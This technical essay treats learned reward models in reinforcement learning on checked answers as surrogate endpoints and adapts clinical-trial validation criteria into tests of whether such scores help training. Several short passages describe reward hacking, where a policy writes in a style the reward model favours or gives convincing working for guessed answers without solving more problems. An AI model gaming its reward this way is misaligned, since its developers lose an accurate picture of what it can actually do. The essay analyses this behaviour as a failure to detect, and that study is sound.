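# When a learned reward model adds information to a verifiable outcome

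## Verifiable outcomes, reward models and surrogate endpoints

Reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. For example, the program may compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run tests on code the model has written. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, and training adjusts the model so that it passes more often. Some developers add a second network, called a reward model, which predicts whether an output will pass. This appears redundant at first, because the program already provides the result that the reward model predicts.

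Since the late 1980s, biostatisticians have studied the closely related question of when a laboratory measurement can stand in for survival or health in a drug trial. Their definitions and tests provide terms for asking when a learned score helps training and when it only adds errors.

### Training on checked answers

In one round of training, the policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs) writes several solutions to a problem, with enough randomness that they differ. Each solution is called a rollout. A program compares each rollout's answer with a reference solution, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The check can be very simple. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an account of a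 reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model must put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule can read it.

"Better" needs a standard of comparison. Older algorithms get one from a value model, a network that estimates the chance of final success from a partial solution. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without that network, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives the formula. For rollout i with reward r_i:

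A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

A_i is the rollout's advantage. An advantage generally measures how much a step raises or lowers the expected final reward, but GRPO makes one estimate for the whole rollout and, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, applies it to every step. Training makes the rollout's text more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strong this effect is.

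For eight rollouts on one problem with rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage of a correct rollout is the square root of the ratio of incorrect to correct rollouts, a form that *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) uses. The advantage of an incorrect rollout is the negative square root of the inverse ratio.

| Correct out of eight | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
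|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rewards are all 0 in the top row and all 1 in the bottom row, so in both rows every reward equals the group's mean and every difference from the mean is 0. Neither group contributes a gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters (leaving aside any separate penalty for drifting from a reference model). *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero. The method can therefore learn only from groups that mix successes and failures.

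This happens often. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all g rollouts in a group agree is p^g + (1 − p)^g, according to *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026). With eight rollouts per group, under 1% of groups agree at a success rate of 50%, but 66% agree at a success rate of 5%, so most of the computation on the hardest problems is wasted. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found total collapse in 28–45% of training batches across models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*.

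In these groups, the check correctly marks all eight rollouts wrong, but the comparison within the group discards this information. He and colleagues recover some of it by adding invented reward values to the group's average, which gives all eight rollouts the same negative advantage. This raised accuracy by 4–6 percentage points without a learned score, so gains from using a reward model on such groups are not necessarily due to the learned score. However, their method cannot distinguish one wrong rollout from another.

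The second row of the table shows a different weakness. When only one of eight rollouts is correct, it receives the strongest reinforcement a correct rollout can get, even if the policy guessed the answer.

### How reward models learn from the same answers

An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained one on about 7,500 grade-school problems. They briefly fine-tuned a language model on the problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. Then they trained a second language model on these roughly 750,000 labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. They called it a verifier; *V-STaR* (2024) calls such a model an outcome-supervised reward model. They used it to select solutions to new problems,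 with the first model writing 100 solutions and the verifier picking one. Researchers later used such scores as the reward in training.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Its labels are harder to get because the program checks only the final answer. People can label the steps by hand, but this is expensive. The labels can also come from checked answers. A model finishes the solution several times from the end of a given step, and that step gets a high label if most of the completions pass. *DeepSeekMath* uses step scores in GRPO by normalising them across the group and giving each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward, so early and late tokens in a rollout can receive different advantages.

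These designs can overlap. Cobbe and colleagues trained their outcome reward model to predict, after every token, the label of the finished solution, so it is also a value model.

DeepSeek has tried training both with and without learned rewards. *DeepSeekMath* scored rollouts with a reward model, even though a rule could judge the answers and had supplied the reward model's own training labels. About a year later, *DeepSeek-R1* used neither outcome nor process reward models on reasoning tasks, because DeepSeek's researchers had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a policy might learn to write in a style that the reward model associates with correct solutions, without solving any more problems.

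### Surrogate and true endpoints

The endpoints of a clinical trial are the outcomes it measures. In a trial of a drug to prevent strokes, stroke is the true endpoint because it is what patients care about. But strokes are infrequent, so the investigators may have to follow thousands of people for years to count enough of them. Blood pressure responds much sooner, and a trial that measures it in place of strokes uses it as a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition in which a surrogate endpoint is expected to predict the benefit but does not measure it directly. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the US regulator approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate endpoint.

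Blood pressure is among the best surrogate endpoints. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* reprints, as a model, a trial report that justifies using it by citing a meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants. In that meta-analysis, the relative risk of stroke fell in proportion to the drop in systolic pressure. But small reductions may not be enough to predict a benefit. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, pooled 18 trials of blood pressure drugs against placebo or no treatment. They calculated that a new trial would need a systolic difference of at least 7.1 mmHg between its arms to predict fewer strokes. They found no such threshold for deaths, though the larger meta-analysis did find a relation with deaths, on weaker evidence than for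 stroke. A good surrogate for stroke may therefore be a poor one for survival. The FDA adds that even validated surrogates can mislead, usually because a treatment has other effects that the surrogate does not capture.

The same roles exist in training:

| Clinical trial | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| Treatment | A change to the policy |
| Patient | A problem attempted |
| Surrogate endpoint (blood pressure) | The reward model's score |
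| True endpoint (stroke) | The checked result |

A "trial" here gives the same problems to the policy before and after a change and checks whether more of the answers pass after it. People tend to overlook the row for treatment. Developers often test whether a reward model scores correct solutions higher than wrong ones, which is easy to do. That corresponds to showing that people with high blood pressure have more strokes. *Considerations in the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (De Gruttola, Clax and colleagues, 2001), the summary of a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health, insists that this is not enough, because a marker that predicts each individual's outcome can still misstate a treatment's effect on that outcome. Formal criteria for a surrogate, beginning with the one that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*,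 try to specify what else is required.

The analogy with clinical trials fails because the true outcome can be much easier to measure here. Trialists accept surrogates because the true endpoint is slow and expensive to measure, or because waiting for it would be unethical. A program that compares two numbers can check every rollout almost instantly. Where such a program exists and works, the usual reasons for using a surrogate don't apply.

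### Replacing the outcome or adding to it

Medicine also uses such measurements as auxiliaries, which fits training better. Investigators analyze an auxiliary measurement together with the true endpoint instead of substituting it for that endpoint. If a patient leaves a trial before having a stroke, for instance, her blood pressure readings still carry some information about the stroke she might have had later. De Gruttola and colleagues note that auxiliary use needs weaker assumptions than substitution does. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) gives a method for studies that observe the true endpoint in only some patients, combining those observations with surrogates for everyone. Beyond the standard assumptions of causal inference, the method requires only that the reasons some outcomes are missing depend only on variables that the investigators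 observed. The surrogate does not have to account for the whole effect of the treatment.

In training, a reward model's score is a surrogate when it is the entire reward. A prediction is auxiliary when the algorithm subtracts it from the checked reward as a baseline to reduce noise. Many designs fall in between, and the label "hybrid" does not specify the role of the score. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, uses the check to sort rollouts into wrong and right, then rescales the reward model's scores into a narrow band around 0 for the wrong ones and around 1 for the right ones. In a group that contains both, the check largely determines the reward and the score makes small adjustments.

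When every rollout in a group is wrong, however, the check gives them all 0, so any differences in reward come from the reward model. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can then turn those small differences into full-sized advantages, unless something else in the design limits them. For that group, the reward model's score acts as a surrogate, whatever its role in the rest of the run. The score could also help most here, since the policy would learn nothing from the check alone.

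### What an imitation of the label could add

A reward model trained to predict a program's verdicts cannot add information about the verdict on a rollout that the program has already checked. If it predicted the labels perfectly, it would return the same zeros and ones, and a group of rollouts that were all marked wrong would still all score zero. Anything the reward model adds must therefore come from scores that differ from the labels. Some of these differences are mistakes. Others may reflect a different fact about the rollout, such as how likely that kind of attempt was to succeed, at which step it went wrong, or whether the program's verdict was wrong.

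That knowledge could have three origins:

- Labels from other problems: a single verdict is one noisy draw, while a network fitted to hundreds of thousands of them can pick up that a certain way of setting up an equation usually ends well.
- Pretraining: the reward model normally starts as a language model that has already absorbed a great deal of mathematics and code, none of which is in the label.
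- Intermediate steps: the program reads only the final answer, while the reward model reads the working.

Cobbe and colleagues offer some support for each of these. Their reward model clearly helped when it was trained on many problems, but not when it was trained on few. It did better when it was also trained on language modelling, and better again when it judged every token instead of only the finished solution. But they also found that a small reward model could rank a much larger model's solutions well, and suspected that it often relied on coarse heuristics. Such a heuristic is informative about the solutions a policy writes now, but may stop being informative once training has rewarded the policy for satisfying it.

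The checked result is also only a measurement, although the discussion so far has treated it as the truth. Some solutions labelled "correct" reach the right number through bad reasoning. The checking program also marks some correct answers wrong because it misreads them, usually when they contain fractions, units or symbolic expressions. *HSRM* (2026) used a language model to recheck the labels that a rule had given to about 255,000 candidate solutions. The model changed 7,788 of them, or 3.1%, and all but 138 of those were correct answers that the rule had marked wrong.

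Rules miss correct answers far more often on problems whose answers are hard to verify. Tao and colleagues collected 750 responses to 250 such problems. One widely available rule recognised 10.1% of the correct answers. The best of the three rules tested recognised 68.4% and passed no wrong ones. A reward model at its most lenient setting recognised 91.7%, including some that every rule missed, but it also passed 46.4% of the wrong answers.

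## Statistical criteria for a valid surrogate

Error rates like these are measured on existing outputs, so a score with low error rates can still give a wrong estimate of the effect of a change in training. Biostatisticians have proposed several criteria for deciding when to trust an improvement in a surrogate.

In all the criteria, Z is the treatment (0 for control, 1 for treated), S is the surrogate and T is the true endpoint. In training, Z is 0 before a change to the policy and 1 after it, S is the score, and T is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

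### Prentice's definition

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Prentice defined a surrogate by what a trial could infer from it: a test of whether the treatment affects S must also be a valid test of whether it affects T. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write this as

f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

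where f is a probability distribution. The treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the true endpoint unchanged. This concerns only whether there is an effect, not how large it is. Prentice considered asking for a quantitative link and decided that a qualitative one would be much easier to apply.

Checking the definition directly would take many trials that measured both endpoints, so Prentice derived conditions that a single dataset can address. The original version deals with rates of death or illness over time. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, restate it for a yes-or-no outcome:

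- Prognosis: P(T = 1 | S) ≠ P(T = 1). The surrogate predicts the outcome.
- Full capture: P(T = 1 | S, Z) = P(T = 1 | S). Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

Later accounts usually add that the treatment must affect both S and T, since otherwise a trial has no effect to explain. To see why the conditions work, split the success rate by surrogate value:

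P(T = 1 | Z) = Σ_s P(T = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

A treatment can change this sum by changing the chance of success at a given surrogate value or by changing how many patients have each value. Full capture rules out the first possibility, so a treatment that does not affect the surrogate cannot affect the outcome.

The reverse inference, from a changed surrogate to a changed outcome, is safe only when the surrogate has two values. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) gives an example with three values, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the outcome. The treatment moves patients from the middle group to both extremes, so the shares go from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. The surrogate's distribution changes a great deal, but the overall outcome rate is 56% in both arms. Prentice excluded such cancellations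 by assumption. Reward models usually give scores on a continuous scale, so these cancellations can occur in many ways.

Full capture is hard to achieve. In Prentice's example, the treatment is mammographic screening, the true endpoint is death from breast cancer, and the surrogate is a diagnosis of advanced cancer. Screening must make no difference to the risk of death among women without the diagnosis, so "advanced" has to include almost every cancer that might kill. The same must be true among women with the diagnosis, which requires a narrow definition. It may not be possible to meet both requirements.

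Under any definition, a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Prentice notes that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol.

### Why one trial cannot confirm full capture

The usual test of full capture adjusts for S and checks whether any treatment effect on T remains. Buyse and Molenberghs applied it to a trial of interferon-α in 190 patients losing their sight to macular degeneration. The surrogate was a loss of at least two lines on the eye chart at six months, and the true endpoint was a loss of at least three lines at one year. Interferon multiplied the odds of the one-year loss by 1.93. After adjustment for the six-month result, the odds ratio was 1.44 and not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

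The surrogate formally passed the test. But a non-significant result can mean either that no effect remains or that the trial was too small to detect it, and an odds ratio of 1.44 is well above the value of 1 that indicates no effect. The test can reject a bad surrogate but can't establish that a surrogate is good, and a small trial will let more bad ones through than a large trial.

Testing for a leftover treatment effect can also reject a valid surrogate. Callegaro and Tibaldi (2019), in *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials*, simulated trials in which an immune response accounted for all of a vaccine's protection. For a vaccine about 95% effective, the standard model still found a leftover vaccine effect in 34% of the trials, instead of the expected 5%. The model had fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, and the resulting error appeared as a vaccine effect. Adding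 a squared term reduced the rate to 4%.

Even with more data and a better curve, a comparison of treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value would be hard to interpret, because randomisation makes the two arms alike only as a whole. If a drug lowers blood pressure in most people, the treated patients whose pressure stays high may be sicker than untreated patients with the same reading. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out more generally that adjusting for a surrogate is not equivalent to controlling it in an experiment, because other causes may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Similarly, a problem on which the policy still scores badly after training may well be harder than one on which it scored equally badly before.

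### The proportion of the effect explained

Since nobody can prove that the remaining effect is zero, Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for:

PE = 1 − β_S / β

Here β is the treatment's effect on T, and β_S is the same effect after adjustment for S. If S fully captured the treatment's effect on T, the proportion explained (PE) would be 1.

Freedman and colleagues use the example of a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine in 3,806 men. The drug's effect on heart attacks and coronary deaths was −0.261 in log-odds, and −0.131 after adjustment for cholesterol at one year. Cholesterol therefore explained 50% of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 591%, which they concede is too wide to be useful.

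The width comes from dividing by β, which most trials estimate imprecisely. In this trial, β was only about two standard errors from zero. Freedman and colleagues calculate that if β were four standard errors from zero, a trial like theirs would have a 92% chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains at least half of the effect, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explains at least three quarters. Investigators have little need for a surrogate when the effect on the true endpoint is that clear.

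Buyse and Molenberghs object further that PE is not a proportion at all. It can fall below 0 or rise above 1. In a later analysis of ovarian cancer trials it came out at 1.34, because adjusting for the surrogate reversed the sign of the treatment effect. They also show that for normally distributed endpoints on a standardised scale,

PE = ρ × α / β

where α is the treatment's effect on S and ρ is the correlation between S and T within the arms. One number thus mixes how closely the endpoints agree in individual patients with how the treatment's two effects compare. They recommend reporting ρ and the "relative effect", β/α, separately.

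The eye trial shows why separating them matters. With visual acuity measured in letters read, ρ was 0.75 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.82), and the relative effect was 1.45 (−0.48 to 3.39). The estimate of ρ is more precise because every patient contributes to it, while the trial provides only one pair of treatment effects for estimating the relative effect.

### Surrogacy within one trial and across many

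The remedy is to collect more pairs. Buyse and colleagues' 2000 paper fits two equations to patient j in trial i:

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij

Each trial has its own control-arm averages (the μ terms) and its own treatment effects, α_i on the surrogate and β_i on the true endpoint. The ε terms are what remains for each patient. Two squared correlations follow:

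R²_indiv = σ_ST² / (σ_SS σ_TT)

R²_trial = d_ab² / (d_aa d_bb)

R²_indiv uses the variances and covariance of the ε terms. It measures how well a patient's surrogate value predicts that patient's outcome, once trial and treatment have been taken into account, which is the predictive part of unit-level surrogacy. R²_trial uses the variances and covariance of α_i and β_i across trials. It measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome, and this is trial-level surrogacy. (A fuller version of the formula also uses the surrogate's control-arm average as a predictor.)

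Among 1,194 patients with advanced ovarian cancer, time to progression was a strong surrogate for survival, with an R²_indiv of 0.89 and an R²_trial of about 0.94. Visual acuity at six months was a weaker surrogate for acuity at one year, with an R²_indiv of 0.48 and an R²_trial of 0.69.

A surrogate can also predict how individual patients will fare without predicting how treatments will affect the outcome. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) cites a set of trials in which patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer, and treatments clearly increased the number of patients whose tumours shrank. Yet the treatments' effects on shrinkage were very poorly correlated with their effects on survival. Shrinkage could therefore help a doctor estimate a patient's prognosis, but not help a regulator choose between drugs.

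Estimating R²_trial requires data from many trials. In simulations for the 2000 paper by Buyse and colleagues, when effects varied little between trials, the full model converged in 98% of runs with 50 trials and 44% of runs with 10. The ovarian data came from only four trials, so Buyse and colleagues split the two largest by treatment centre to obtain 50 units. Every centre tested the same pair of treatments, so the result is weak evidence about other drugs.

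A few trials can also dominate the correlation. Across ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation fell to 0.74 without one 150-patient trial that had extreme benefits on both. Buyse and colleagues conclude from these data that a good validation needs several treatments that differ in efficacy.

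### The surrogate threshold effect

It is hard to say what value of R²_trial is high enough, as Mitchell Gail and colleagues objected in 2000. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) recounts a further objection. If R²_trial is below 1, some uncertainty about the effect on T remains however large the new trial is, whereas measuring T directly could reduce that uncertainty towards zero.

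Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, responded with a measure in clinical units, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. To find it, fit the relation between α_i and β_i in past trials, draw a 95% prediction interval around it, and solve for the α at which the interval's lower limit reaches zero:

E(β | α) − 1.96 × SD(β | α) = 0

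For an endpoint where benefit means a reduction, the relevant limit is the upper one. The 7.1 mmHg that Lassere and colleagues calculated for blood pressure and stroke is a threshold of this kind. In early colorectal cancer, a treatment has to cut the risk of recurrence or death by at least 7% for that reduction to predict longer survival. In advanced disease, it has to cut the risk of progression or death by at least 14%, or 23% excluding one extreme trial.

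These figures hold only if the new trial's effect on the surrogate is known exactly. In practice, the effect's whole confidence interval should lie beyond the threshold. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, also distinguish the threshold that unlimited past data would give from the one that the available trials support. A surrogate that is good in principle can still be useless if there are too few trials to estimate the relation precisely.

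The threshold still depends on the main assumption that the next treatment will behave like past ones. The colorectal trials tested chemotherapy, and Buyse and colleagues warn that newer antibody drugs work in substantially different ways.

### Principal stratification

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin took a different route in 2002, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, summarise. Each patient has two potential surrogate values: S(0), the value under control, and S(1), the value under treatment. Likewise, each has two potential outcomes, T(0) and T(1). S is a "principal surrogate" if, for every value s,

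among patients with S(0) = S(1) = s, T(0) and T(1) have the same distribution.

In other words, the treatment has no effect on the outcome in patients whose surrogate it would not change. This criterion avoids the unfair comparison described above. Whether a patient has S(0) = S(1) does not depend on which treatment she receives, so the treated and untreated patients in this group are comparable.

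Investigators cannot observe who belongs to this group, because each patient receives only one treatment and so provides only one of the two values of S. They have to estimate the other. In vaccine trials, as Callegaro and Tibaldi explain, they estimate the immune response that unvaccinated participants would have had if vaccinated. Such estimates need assumptions that the trial's data cannot fully check. The condition also does not specify how well S predicts T when S does change, so Frangakis and Rubin required good prediction separately.

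### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that predicts success and still reduce success. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the surrogate paradox in 2007. Simple numbers are enough to produce it:

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good surrogate | 50% | 80% |
| Success with a good surrogate | 60% | 40% |
| Success with a bad surrogate | 20% | 10% |
| Overall success | 40% | 34% |

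The overall success rates are 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% and 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. In both arms, the odds of success are six times as high when the surrogate is good as when it is not, so by that measure the surrogate is equally predictive with and without treatment.

If the treatment had only moved patients from bad to good surrogate values, success would have risen by 12 percentage points, to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52%. But success rates were also lower at each surrogate value, which reduced overall success by 18 points, for a net loss of 6. In Freedman and colleagues' model, the proportion explained would be about −2.1. Full capture fails because success at the same surrogate value differs between the arms, but an investigator who measured only the surrogate would see only its improvement from 50% to 80%.

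*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that Tyler VanderWeele proposed in 2013 for judging the danger. Might the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might the surrogate and the outcome be correlated only because something else causes both? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? To illustrate the third, suppose that among 100 patients, a treatment improves the surrogate in 40 whose outcome does not depend on it and worsens it in 10 whose outcome does. The surrogate improves on balance, but up to 10 patients do worse.

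The statistical criteria do not remove the need for judgement on these questions. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, a surrogate can pass under either of the main validation frameworks without ruling out the surrogate paradox. Part of the reason is that validation relies on finite data from treatments already tried, and the paradox may still occur with a new treatment.

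### Testing a reward model

All three of VanderWeele's routes have counterparts in training. The policy might learn to write convincing working for guessed answers, so that high-scoring rollouts pass less often than they used to. A reward model might favour short solutions because easy problems tend to have both short solutions and right answers, although writing less does not make a problem easier. Or training might improve the solutions to problems that the policy already solves but make it worse at others.

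Each criterion translates into a test:

| Criterion | Test for a reward model | Result that counts against the score |
|---|---|---|
| Full capture | Compare rollouts with equal scores from before and after a training change | Their pass rates differ |
| Proportion explained | Estimate the change's effect on passing, with and without adjustment for the score | The proportion is far from 1 |
| R²_indiv | Correlate scores with checked results among rollouts from the same policy | The correlation is weak |
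| R²_trial | Correlate effects on the mean score with effects on the pass rate across many training changes | The correlation is weak |
| Surrogate threshold effect | Find the smallest rise in mean score that predicts a rise in the pass rate | Training rarely produces a rise that large |
| Principal surrogacy | Find problems whose scores the change left alone, and compare their pass rates | The pass rate moved anyway |

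When the score is a probability, full capture means that a reward model calibrated before the change stays calibrated after it. If 60% of the rollouts it scores at 0.6 pass before the change, 60% of such rollouts must still pass afterwards, and likewise at every other score. The mean score then equals the pass rate both before and after. In the example above, a reward model that gave 0.6 to "good" rollouts and 0.2 to "bad" ones would be perfectly calibrated at first, with a mean score of 0.40. After training, its mean score would be 0.52, but 34% of rollouts would pass.

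Principal surrogacy is easier to test here than in medicine because developers can give the same problem to both the old policy and the new one, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. Rollouts vary by chance, so developers need many per problem. They should use one set of rollouts to find the problems where the surrogate did not change, and another to compare pass rates on those problems.

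The usual accuracy test, on a fixed set of outputs with known results, gives only the predictive part of the unit-level evidence. No treatment varies within the set, so it contains no α_i or β_i, and enlarging it only makes the estimate of unit-level accuracy more precise. In the example, treating "good" as a prediction of success is right for 70% of the original policy's rollouts. Retesting on a fixed set of those rollouts will keep giving 70%, even though the prediction is right for only 50% of the new policy's rollouts. Weir and Taylor report that guidance from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the British health service, also rejects relying on patient-level association alone.

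A trial-level test would need many training changes, each with its effect measured on both the mean score and the pass rate, using problems kept out of training. The medical experience suggests some rules for choosing them:

- The changes should differ in kind, for example in training data, starting model, length of training and reward. Twenty checkpoints from one run resemble twenty centres testing the same drug.
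- Some should help a lot, some a little and some not at all, and the analysis should be repeated without the most extreme run.
- Some should train directly on the score. A relation found among changes that never targeted the score may fail for those that do, much as blood pressure cannot be assumed to work for cholesterol drugs.

The estimates also have to be precise. With 1,000 independent attempts before a change and 1,000 after it, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is about 2.2 percentage points at a pass rate near 40%, which is larger than the effect of many training changes. When the score and the check use the same rollouts, a lucky batch raises both, so the estimated effects will be correlated even if the true effects are not. Scoring one batch and checking another removes this source of correlation but requires extra rollouts.

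A reward model that met all of these criteria might still not be worth adding. The criteria establish whether a score could safely replace the outcome. When the program has already supplied the outcome, no replacement is needed, so the score has to be useful in some other way.

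## When a prediction is more precise than the observed outcome

Predictions can reduce noise. Whether a particular patient has a stroke depends partly on chance, so the number of strokes in a trial varies more than the patients' underlying risk does. An accurate prediction of the risk excludes that chance variation. Under some conditions, an estimate that uses predictions is therefore more precise than one that uses the outcomes.

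The law of total variance splits the variation in an outcome T into two parts:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | S)] + Var(E[T | S])

The first part is the average variance among cases with the same surrogate value S, which S cannot predict. The second is the variance of the prediction, E[T | S]. In the control arm of the surrogate paradox example, half the patients had a 60% chance of success and half had a 20% chance, for an average of 40%. A yes-or-no outcome with success chance p has variance p(1 − p), so the total variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The average variance within the two groups is (0.24 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.20, and the variance of the predictions is 0.04. Replacing each patient's outcome with the correct prediction would remove five sixths of the variance and leave the average at 40%.

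### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use this fact to estimate effects that take years to appear. They combine two datasets. An experiment records the treatment and several short-term outcomes, but not the long-term outcome. An observational dataset records the short-term and long-term outcomes, but not the treatment. The method has three steps:

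1. In the observational data, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term outcomes and people's background characteristics. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average index of the treated and control groups.

In a linear model without background variables, you can estimate a treatment's effect on the long-term outcome by multiplying its effect on each short-term outcome by that outcome's coefficient in the prediction, then adding the results. For example, an estimate of how smaller classes affect graduation could combine their effects on mathematics and reading scores.

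Besides a fair comparison between treated and untreated people, the method needs two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is Prentice's full-capture condition with background variables added. The second, comparability, means that people with the same short-term outcomes and background have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both datasets. Researchers cannot test these assumptions with the data because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

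If the assumptions hold and the observational dataset is very large, the index gives a more precise estimate than measuring the long-term outcome directly in an experiment of the same size. The gain comes from removing the variance that the surrogates cannot predict. With a smaller observational dataset, errors in the fitted prediction offset some of the gain.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on nine years of records from a 1980s Californian job-training programme. They treated one site, Riverside, as the experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 controls. They used 13,725 people at three other sites as the observational dataset. Over the 36 quarters, the Riverside programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

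| Basis of the estimate | Effect on employment (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Index from 1 quarter | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Index from 3 quarters | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Index from 6 quarters | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| Index from 12 quarters | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Observed outcome over 36 quarters | 6.4 | 1.2 |

The six-quarter index gave an estimate close to the observed effect, with half the standard error of the observed estimate, and it was available seven and a half years sooner. The one-quarter index had the smallest standard error but the worst estimate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.7 points, far below the true effect. A standard error measures sampling noise, so more data would have narrowed the interval without correcting the estimate.

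Because the full records contained both treatment and outcome, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. Adjusting for one quarter of short-term outcomes left a treatment effect of 5.2 points, so surrogacy clearly failed. Adjusting for six quarters left only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Comparability failed its test even with six quarters, although the difference between sites was only 1.1 points. Much of the precision depended on assuming surrogacy. Without that assumption, the six-quarter data only bounded the effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

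### How a precise estimate can be wrong

Surrogacy can fail even when a treatment works entirely through the surrogate. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming service that uses early viewing to predict whether subscribers will stay. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to stay. A redesign that increases viewing does not give anyone more free time, so a prediction learned from ordinary subscribers overstates the redesign's effect.

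*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) uses a small model to show how large the error can be. Let Z be 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated people, U be free time, S = Z + U be viewing, and T = S + U be the long-term outcome. The treatment raises S by 1, and therefore T by 1. But among untreated people S equals U, so T equals 2S. An index learned from them therefore predicts an effect of 2, twice the true effect. In training, how easy a problem is could play the role of free time.

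*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) corrects for this failure with additional variables that carry information about unmeasured factors such as free time. The method also allows for unmeasured factors that influence both treatment and outcome in the observational data. It still has to assume that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, because treatment and outcome never appear together in the data.

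When some long-term outcomes are available, investigators can compare the index with an estimate that does not assume surrogacy. The comparison often misses serious errors. Chen hid most of the outcomes in a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers and estimated the effect from the rest. The surrogate index had a bias of 24.9%, and its 95% intervals contained the right answer only 7.2% of the time. Yet the comparison detected a problem in just 11% of the random splits. (Technology companies have also tested such indices across many of their own experiments.)

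### What surrogates add without surrogacy

*On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* asks how much surrogates help if investigators do not assume surrogacy. It derives efficiency bounds, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples, for four kinds of dataset:

| Outcome observed for | Surrogate observed for | Lowest possible variance |
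|---|---|---|
| Some patients | Nobody | Highest |
| Some patients | The same patients | No lower than without the surrogate |
| Some patients | Everyone | Lower, if the surrogate is predictive |
| Everyone | Everyone | Lowest, and the same without the surrogate |

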